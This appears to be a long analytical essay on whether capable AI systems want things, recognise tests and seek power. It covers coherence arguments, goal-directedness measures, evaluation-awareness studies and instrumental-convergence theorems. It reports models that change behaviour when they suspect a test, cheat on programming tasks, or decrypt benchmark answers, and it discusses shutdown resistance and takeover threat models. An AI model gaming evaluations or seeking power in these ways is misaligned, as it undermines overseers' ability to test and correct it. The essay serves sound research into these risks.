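Soares argues that the world is too complicated for anyone to foresee every obstacle in a long project. A system that drifted towards a new target whenever it met an obstacle would rarely finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to its original target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. He admits that the connection between finishing long projects and wanting in this sense is almost a tautology.

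He also claims, with only a brief defence, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and friends, and later invented contraception. Yudkowsky made a related point to Alexander about an imaginary program trained to play the video game Minecraft. As long as the program stays in the environment it trained in, training will have removed any tendency that lowers its score there. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the system aims at the score or at something that happens to correlate with it.

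One reader challenged Soares with the example of a chess program, which makes excellent long plans but will not try to stop you if you flip over the board or refuse to move its pieces. The reader concluded that either the program "wants" to win, and wanting doesn't help us predict behaviour in the real world, or it doesn't, and long-term planning is possible without wanting.

Soares had already granted that a chess program shows a kind of want-like behaviour, since it reliably steers the board to checkmate, and he regarded the difference between this and broader wanting as one of degree. That seems right, but the important part of the definition is then which obstacles the system can overcome. A chess program can overcome only an opponent's legal moves. An engineering project can go wrong because of suppliers, weather, software or people, so a system that completed many such projects would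 have to overcome a far wider range of obstacles. Soares's argument therefore gives little reason to worry about superhuman chess and more reason to worry about success at long, open-ended work.

Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he thought Soares overstated the connection. He argued that AI systems were getting steadily better at longer tasks without seeming to want much. In his view, anyone who had expected otherwise should count this as evidence against the connection, or at least name a task that an AI system could not do without wanting things.

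Christiano also distinguished between finding actions and having aims. A system may be very good at finding the action that would get the most X, and just as good at finding the one that would get the most Y. If "wanting" X only means proposing good, adaptable strategies for X when prompted to, then people can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments for AI risk need a kind of wanting that people can't control or test. Christiano called it a "sleight of hand" to establish the harmless kind and then draw conclusions about the dangerous one.

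A defender of Soares accepted part of this. He held that a language model with a suitable prompt and harness already wants what its user asks for, and that future systems will be further along the same spectrum. He thought it important whether people can see and control those wants, but considered this a separate question that the definition of wanting should not settle in advance. He expected control to be much easier while models wrote out their reasoning honestly, and worried about what would happen if they stopped.

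Other readers looked for ways to get long tasks done without a system that has long-term aims. One suggested training a model on a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The model would then learn to take actions the rater approves of, rather than to finish the project at any cost. It might also do the job less well, and nobody knew how much less.

Another idea is an oracle, a system that only answers questions about what to do. Soares had argued earlier that an oracle couldn't supply a complete plan in advance, because even chess has too many possible continuations to write down. Someone would have to consult it again after every move. His critics saw no problem with that, since the person can keep asking. But the oracle and the person together form a system that steers around obstacles, even if the oracle alone does not. If a program replaces the person, there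 may be nobody to object to a bad plan. Many AI agents work in roughly this way, with a harness that repeatedly prompts a model for the next action.

Christiano has the stronger argument about definitions. Success at long tasks is close to proof that the whole system keeps to a target while it works. It is much weaker evidence that the model would keep to that target after someone gave it a different one. The obvious test is to change the instructions and see whether any aim persists. Even a system with a fully controllable aim poses some danger, because it might pursue what a user asked for by means the user would never have accepted.

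### Money pumps and coherence arguments

Another argument for expecting capable systems to be goal-directed concerns avoidable losses. Suppose an agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always takes the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability:

expected utility = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

According to coherence arguments, if an agent doesn't act as though it were maximising expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept but that are sure to leave it worse off. On this view, a highly capable agent would avoid sure losses, so it should act as though it were maximising expected utility and push consistently towards outcomes with high utility.

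Grace gives the example of an agent that likes apples more than bananas, bananas and oranges equally, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. No set of numbers can represent these circular preferences. Suppose the agent will pay a cent to exchange a fruit for one it likes more. It starts with an apple, pays a cent for a pear, and pays another for an orange. It swaps the orange for a banana at no charge, then pays a third cent to get an apple again. The agent has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

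The example shows that circular preferences can be expensive. Several critics deny that the argument can get from there to goal-directed AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. To reach a worrying conclusion, one has to assume that the utilities depend on something more ordinary, such as how much money or territory the agent ends up with. That assumption doesn't follow from the fact that an agent avoids sure losses.

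The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the theorems people usually cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. An agent may have no preference between two things without valuing them equally. For example, it might prefer a fresh apple to a bruised one but be unable to rank either against a pear. It could then trade the fresh apple for the pear and the pear for the bruised apple, which would be a sure loss. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the fresh apple, it will refuse the bruised one. No utility function fits its preferences, because the pear would need the same utility as both apples, yet nobody can exploit the agent through a series of trades. After the first trade, however, the rule makes the agent act as though it ranked the pear above the bruised apple, so its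 choices may look more like a maximiser's as it gains experience.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, concluded that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it does not follow that it will act as if it maximised expected utility. One reason to doubt the inference is that a system only needs to avoid the losses it is likely to meet. If nobody ever offers it the sequence of fruit trades that would exploit a circular preference, it loses nothing by having that preference, and neither training nor competition will remove it.

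Grace adds that a system which does try to become more coherent may make little progress. The fruit-trading agent might notice that it sometimes prefers oranges to pears and sometimes the reverse, and decide to value them equally. It would then lose two cents instead of three on each trip around the circle, but its preferences would still be circular.

Coherence arguments are probably best read as identifying a pressure toward consistency, of unknown strength. They give some reason to expect that a capable agent that trades, negotiates or invests will remove its most damaging inconsistencies. They don't let us infer anything more from a chess rating, because a chess program has only one scale of outcomes to be consistent about.

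### Weaker and stronger kinds of goal-directedness

More broadly, Grace objects that people give reasons to expect one kind of goal-directedness and then draw conclusions about another. The kind that makes almost any goal dangerous is utility maximisation, in which a system takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal. No physical system can do this perfectly, because it would require too much computation. Grace therefore uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything, including a person, that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser.

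Weakly goal-directed systems make an outcome much more likely but do not look for new ways to bring it about or try to make themselves more consistent. Grace imagines AI systems that work to make Walmart profitable. Like people with ordinary business jobs, they plan strategy and forecast what competitors will do, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains. A world full of such systems might look much like the present one.

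Customers might prefer weak pseudo-agents, just as employers often choose people who follow the rules over people who would advance the company in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers tend to cause unpleasant surprises, the most profitable AI systems may be those that do most of what their users want and stop there. Grace accepts that the market could still produce more agency than is good for society, because people other than the buyer will bear some of the harm.

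The main doubt is whether weak pseudo-agents can do the most valuable work. Grace's example of a house-tidying system made of fixed reflexes is convincing because houses are fairly predictable. If Soares is right, reflexes would stop being enough as tasks became longer and less familiar. A company that wanted an AI system to develop a new drug would be paying for the ability to find approaches nobody had thought of.

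Grace also suggests that a single scale from weak to strong may be misleading. AlphaZero, for example, searches for new ways to win much more thoroughly than a person does, so in that respect it is far from weak, but it can use only legal moves. It helps to ask separately how hard a system searches and how wide a range of actions it searches over. Superhuman play is good evidence of how hard a program searches, but it is almost no evidence of how wide that range is.

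### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that applies the behavioural definition. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), a system is goal-directed towards an outcome under this measure to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be looking for cheese.

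The calculation compares two ways of predicting the mouse. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other assumes that it favours moves that lead to cheese, with a strength that one adjusts to fit its behaviour as closely as possible. The score is the average advantage of the adjusted prediction:

score = average of log₂(adjusted probability of the move made / random probability of that move)

At a single junction with two paths, the random prediction is always 50%. The score then depends on how often the mouse takes the path to the cheese:

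| Share of visits on which the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

The measure is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A chess program could score very highly for winning and zero for keeping its power supply on, if its moves have no effect on the power. That matches Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo. But the score also grows with the number of decisions, since ten junctions allow up to ten bits. A high total could come from a long game with a trivial goal, so ranking systems by their totals on different tasks would be a mistake.

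Lack of ability also lowers the score. A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell may choose no better than one that doesn't care about cheese. Unlike consistent success, failure alone could therefore reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating what a language model is able to do, calculating how well it could perform if it fully used those abilities, and comparing that with its actual performance. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Everitt's team found that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

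### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues combined the behavioural and mechanistic approaches in one study. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from completely open to mazes with no loops.

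On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. In open grids it made no mistakes, and in full mazes 67% of its moves were optimal. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, had no statistically significant effect, so the model was apparently responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

The model also managed an intermediate step: when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

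The prompt explained what keys and doors did, and the task didn't reward collecting a key for its own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having. This bears on Christiano's claim that people can set a model's aims through the prompt. The prompt mostly determined the model's choices, but an association from training also influenced them. That influence was weak and harmless, and may have been only a mistake about whether the key would be useful rather than a lasting aim.

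The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal near their true locations but showed the walls less clearly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

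That conclusion is plausible but should be treated with some caution. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so even a fairly inaccurate reconstruction of the grid would make some wrong moves look optimal by chance. The model's moves also usually fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

The researchers could read parts of the model's plans as well. They predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time from its activity just before it answered, compared with 25% by chance. Using activity from before the model began reasoning, they correctly predicted five moves in a row about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

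Unlike Jenner and colleagues, they had little success in showing that this information controls the model's behaviour. Changing the activity in any single layer did not alter the model's choices. Changing all the layers at once did, but only at certain points in the text. The study is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can carry something like a map and a short plan, but weaker evidence that it uses them to choose its actions. It covers one small model and one simple kind of task, with a goal the researchers chose.

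### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on choices the observer makes. Their main argument concerns how finely one describes a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger. All of these goals fit the same run, and one can always add another detail to make a new candidate.

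They also give cases in which MacDermott's measure seems to fail. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path leads into it, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves exactly like one that wanders at random. The method also assumes a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, including what the other guesses about it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

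They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Goals may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse that learns to look for something yellow could in effect be looking for cheese without representing cheese.

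The black-hole case is less damaging than it looks, since zero is a reasonable score for a mouse whose choices make no difference. The experiment with 1,000 networks is also weak evidence, because reordering a network's units rearranges its parameters without changing what it does, which makes a goal particularly hard to find in the raw parameters. A plan would be easier to find in the network's activity, from which Jenner and colleagues read future chess moves.

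The argument about description is stronger, but observers can often narrow down the candidate goals by finding situations where those goals would lead to different actions. A Go program that aims to win and one that aims to win by as many points as possible will both usually play well. When they are comfortably ahead, only the first has a reason to give up points for safety. AlphaGo was known for doing this, which is evidence that it aimed to win rather than to maximise its margin. Tests like this will never rule out every alternative, but they can rule out the ones that matter for a particular decision, such as whether an agent will accept an instruction to stop.

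Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score for goal-directedness means little without a stated outcome, set of obstacles and model of the environment. The score is relative to those choices, but speed is also relative to a frame of reference, and people can still measure it and agree on the answer. Rajcic and Søgaard say they don't consider the existing measures fundamentally misguided, and they mainly ask researchers to be open about their assumptions and to use the measures only where they fit.

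Arghal and colleagues propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and watching how persistently they act as conditions change, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They acknowledge that a simulation is only useful if it resembles the way people will really use the agents, which keeps changing. They also note that a system with harmful aims might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so served those aims. Mice and chess programs don't present this difficulty. If an agent recognised that it was in a simulation, its behaviour there would reveal little about it.

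## Situational awareness: whether a system knows what it is and where it is

An agent can recognise a simulation only if it has some situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and the ability to act on that knowledge. Researchers can test these parts separately. To test self-knowledge, they might ask a model whether it is a person or a program, or which company trained it. To test knowledge of circumstances, they can show it a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. To test the ability to act on such knowledge, they can set a task that requires it. For example, they might tell a model to answer in French if it is a language model and in English if it is a person, without telling it which it is.

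A system may have one part of situational awareness and lack another. For example, developers can train a model to reply "I am an AI assistant" to certain questions, but the model may still be unable to use that fact for anything else.

Situational awareness doesn't require consciousness. A phone stores its model number, location and battery level, and dims its screen when the battery runs low, but few people think it has experiences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports measurements of how the model reacts to tests, but on whether the model has experiences, Anthropic says only that it remains "deeply uncertain".

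### Why a chess engine has none

A chess engine has no situational awareness, however well it plays, because its inputs, its moves and the positions it searches represent only the game. If the operator reaches for the power switch, the engine's input doesn't change, and none of the positions it searches represents a computer that is off. Running the engine on faster hardware lets it search deeper but doesn't enable it to represent that hardware.

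Making a chess engine stronger improves its representation of the board and nothing else. Jenner and colleagues found representations of future moves in Leela's network because these help it choose its current move. Representing an off switch would not help, and nothing in Leela's training games could have taught it that off switches exist. A language model that plays much worse chess can explain what an off switch is and who could use one on it.

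### A Go player that can see and do more

Suppose that designers widen a Go program one step at a time and retrain it after each change:

| What the designers add | What the program could learn to do | Would a stronger program be more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it sees the board and places stones | win games | no |
| The opponent's name and past games | set traps for that opponent | no |
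| Readings from its own computer, including a warning before each shutdown | play faster when a shutdown is near | no |
| A reward for total wins over a year | lose some games so that people keep playing | very slightly |
| Messages to opponents and operators | persuade, bargain or mislead | yes |
| Commands on a computer with internet access | copy itself or obtain more computing power | yes, much more |

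With readings from its own computer, the program has a crude form of situational awareness because it can represent a coming shutdown and adjust its play, though it can still only place stones. With the yearly reward, training could produce one of Yudkowsky's more frightening players, the one that loses on purpose. That player influences people a little through its moves alone, and a better planner would influence them more effectively.

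Once a Go program can send messages, its actions have effects that people would notice outside the game, so its skill starts to matter seriously. The relevant skill is predicting how people will respond, which a Go rating doesn't measure.

A wider range of actions is not enough on its own either. If the designers gave the original program internet commands without training it on what they do, it would issue them roughly at random. It might break something, but getting better at Go would not make the damage worse. The danger grows with ability only if the program also has a model of what its commands do and a goal that those effects could serve. Even then, it would not necessarily seek power.

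### How language models pick it up

A language model can acquire this knowledge from its training text, without a special sensor. The text includes research papers, news stories and forum arguments about how companies train language models, which benchmarks they use and how people try to catch the models misbehaving. By learning to predict such text, a model learns facts about AI the same way it learns facts about volcanoes.

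The model also has to connect those facts to itself. Developers provide part of that connection by training it to answer as an assistant with a particular name and maker. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a description alone is enough for a model to behave as described. They trained models on statements about invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin replies in German", without any examples of Pangolin's replies. When they later prompted a model as Pangolin, it could reply in German. So a model can act on descriptions of a system in its training data when it takes that system's role.

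Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether the internal activity of six open models differs between tests and ordinary use. They built a probe, a simple formula applied to a network's activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The probe distinguished benchmark questions from real users' prompts better than chance in every model. The developers of two of the models, both named Olmo, have released versions from several stages of training. The probe already worked on the versions trained only to predict text, and it worked better on those also trained on examples of good answers. Later stages of training made little difference.

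Anthropic's training records for Mythos 5.1 show something similar. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already referred to a grader in most of its long programming episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention one, and the rate hardly rose afterwards. This suggests the behavior came mainly from earlier training, though it doesn't show which part.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering details of particular training environments and evaluations out of the text that developers train potentially dangerous models on. Cam points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a published reinforcement-learning method, strengthens some behaviours and not others. Cam admits that the case for filtering so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. If filtering worked, that would also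 be good evidence about where models get their knowledge of how they are trained and evaluated.

### Testing whether models recognise tests

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the first broad test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024). Its more than 13,000 questions fall into seven categories and test, among other things, whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own writing, predicts its own behaviour and can tell a test from real use. All 16 models in the study beat chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

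Needham, Edkins and colleagues then studied whether models can recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which came from evaluations and which from ordinary use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best overall score was 0.83, and the best on transcripts of agents using tools was 0.95.

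*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, and the score is the share of its answers that indicate a test. Most of the questions are directly about whether the transcript comes from a test, but others are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone real harm. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that works well on one model can work poorly on another.

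The 12 models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Size may explain part of that for Anthropic, since Opus is much larger than Haiku.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test design. All the models they checked tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as real use. The choice of model to write the ordinary transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change which model scored higher, so small differences between models on these tests mean little.

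A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a model is usually right when it flags a session as a test. When six models judged transcripts of ordinary coding work, they chose "evaluation" about half the time. They could still get a good AUROC if they chose it even more often for actual tests. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and only 10% of real sessions, which is about as good as the best score above. If one session in a hundred is a test, the model will flag about 11 of them, and only one of those will be a test. If it changed its behaviour whenever it flagged a session, it would usually be doing so in a real one.

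### Recognising a test without being asked

These experiments measure what a model can do when someone raises the question, but not how often it considers the question unprompted. The early evidence on that was anecdotal. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus was asked to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text, and it remarked that someone might have inserted the sentence to test whether it was paying attention. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, later found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation up to a third of the time in some of its tests.

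Counting such remarks misses whatever a model does not write down, so Anthropic also uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. In one simulated conversation, set over many months, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned grading, but the tool described the model's activity with phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". The model behaved well throughout, and its written reasoning did not mention the possibility of a role-play or a test until much later.

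The newest figures come from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. As cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains, an AI investigator with access to a model's internal activity reviews transcripts from Anthropic's audit, and a judge model scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The shares of transcripts that reached 6 were:

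| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes the model act better or worse. That is a fair complaint, because the direction isn't obvious. In some audit transcripts, an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to recognise a test of whether it would refuse a request, and it complied anyway. The percentages also have no comparison with real use. A model that suspected a test everywhere would score highly on an audit made up of simulated scenarios.

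The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models.

### Whether "this is a test" is only a phrase

A sceptic can explain much of this without assuming that the models have situational awareness. Models are trained on many exam questions and many stories about AI systems under test, so "this looks like an evaluation" may be a learned response to multiple-choice formatting or tidy prose.

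Many smaller models that seem to recognise tests are largely recognising the format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell tests from real use in chat transcripts from Needham's collection, and 24 beat chance. They then used prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing, because it had mostly been detecting the format. The best score on these prompts was 0.622.

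A model's output is also a poor guide to its internal state. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's reading of a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction in the network's activity predicted it just as well.

The better replies to the sceptic come from behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13% of those that said a grader would assess the answer, and 12% of those that said the situation was real. If the models were acting on a belief about whether they were in a test, the two introductions should have had opposite effects. The models may instead have become more careful when a prompt stressed that the answer mattered.

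A small experiment on newer models gives the reply more support. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a programming task that offers an easy way to cheat and added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Both models could presumably understand the line, but only the newer one changed its behaviour much. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other tempting environments, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

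peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case the result would show obedience to a hint rather than a belief about the situation. And other models don't always behave better when the stakes seem real: when the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cyberattack by Claude Mythos 5, telling the model that its target was a real person did not reduce the attacks.

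Changing a model's internal activity avoids the problem of hints, because the prompt stays the same. According to Li and colleagues, several teams have strengthened or removed the signals associated with being tested, and this changed safety-related behaviour. That result is hard to explain if the signals only make the model produce a phrase.

In at least one case, a model acted on recognising a test instead of only commenting on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test that requires finding obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. It had to infer its circumstances and then use the inference, so it wasn't just repeating a learned phrase. These runs show that a leading model has this ability, but they don't show how often it affects ordinary work.

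### Does awareness rise with capability?

Situational awareness has usually risen with capability across successive general-purpose models, as results from Li and colleagues and Anthropic's audits suggest. But it doesn't depend on capability alone. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although it considers its recent Opus and Mythos models more capable. Laine and colleagues found that general knowledge only partly predicted scores on their situational awareness dataset. Models trained as assistants scored higher on the dataset than the same models before that training, but did no better on general knowledge.

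In the open models that Nayan and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, and letting the model reason before answering did not reliably raise it. Size may affect a network's internal representations more than its answers. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the internal signal increased steadily with size in four model families.

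For a general-purpose model, a high score is indirect evidence of situational awareness, because the same broad training produces both. An unidentified system that passes a difficult law exam has probably learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it probably about AI systems, so it is likely to know a good deal about what it is. Beating a Go champion is much weaker evidence of what else a system knows, because the system may have learned from nothing but Go.

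If we had the results of a direct test of a system's situational awareness, the exam would add little further evidence about it. Similarly, once we know what inputs and training a Go-only program had, its wins add little further evidence about whether it is aware of its situation.

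## Instrumental convergence: whether a strong player would seek power

The fifth step in the argument from a score to a takeover is that a capable, goal-directed and aware system would probably seek power. People usually defend this step with the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is that some means, such as survival and resources, help achieve almost any final goal (something an agent values for its own sake), so many agents will pursue them.

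Chess was one of the original examples of instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, opens by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. It argues that, unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes this passage and a similar one from a standard AI textbook published thirteen years later. The textbook describes a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power, and treats this as a logical result of making victory the machine's only objective.

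Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses the argument: a machine that is off can't play chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from a Utrecht University research project, argues instead that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches, so more computing power could not lead it to pursue that goal in the outside world.

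Both seem right, but they describe different machines. Omohundro's robot has a goal about whether chess gets played and can tell that someone might switch it off, while an ordinary chess engine only compares board positions.

### Useful means, pursued means and catastrophe

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the best-known statement of the thesis. It lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible could use more computers, and would calculate fewer decimals if someone changed its goal. Later writers often group these means under the term "power".

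Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people use the thesis to make three different claims:

- Some means would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

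Each claim is stronger than the one before. In his definition, which covers the first two, Bostrom infers that agents will pursue whatever is useful for their goals, but they may not. *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of Gallow's goals but take more time than it is worth. Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law.

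Predicting catastrophe requires an even larger inference. Nearly everyone pursues some money, few people rob banks for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The familiar examples of instrumental convergence mostly support the claim that agents seek some resources, but a forecast of takeover needs the claim that they would try to control the world.

Bostrom acknowledges some of these limits, noting that an agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that acquiring more resources takes too much effort. His main concern is a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which could gain resources so easily that even a small benefit would justify the effort. He gives the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could continue acquiring resources to keep rechecking its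 count, as long as it had nothing better to do.

The same reasoning applies to the textbook's chess machine, which hijacks computers to make a likely win slightly more likely. But this reasoning only applies to a system that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, the strongest kind of goal-directedness that Grace describes. A person who wanted 32 paperclips would stop after counting them twice, even if a third count would make an error slightly less likely.

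### One outcome or many

The case for the second claim, that agents will pursue these means, rests on a simple mathematical argument. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single outcome such as shutdown, or right, which lets it choose any one of N other outcomes. We know nothing about its goals, so we assign each of the N + 1 outcomes a value at random, independently and from the same range, with no ties.

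The agent will go left only if the outcome there is the best of all. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so

P(left) = 1 / (N + 1)

P(right) = N / (N + 1)

With two outcomes on the right, the agent keeps its options open 67% of the time. That rises to 90% with nine outcomes and 99% with 99. The agent goes right because the outcome it wants most is probably there, and it would do so even if it didn't fear shutdown or enjoy having options.

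The result depends on the agent being able to choose among the N outcomes. If the outcome on the right were picked at random, the agent would compare the outcome on the left with the average of those on the right. With values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it would go left half the time, however large N was. The outcomes on the right must also differ in value. If the agent valued them all equally, they would count as one outcome, and it would again go left half the time.

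### How the theorems extend the example

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Each state gives a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal agent acts to collect the most discounted reward on average.

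Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the discounted total reward an optimal agent would expect to collect starting from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being there, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move once to another state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

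They also do not need to assume that goals are random. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging it among the states. Suppose there are four permanent outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 5, 3, 2 and 1. These can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 5 in six of them. An agent that cares only about the long run would therefore choose shutdown in six arrangements and avoid it in the other 18, or 75%. This equals N/(N + 1) with N = 3, and any four different rewards would give the same result.

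The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the options after the first action include a copy of all the options after the second, with only the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal in at least as many arrangements as the second. A related result shows that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one permanent state, including shutdown.

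Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but varying the rewards. In one position, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, which leads to a single "game over" state. Other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

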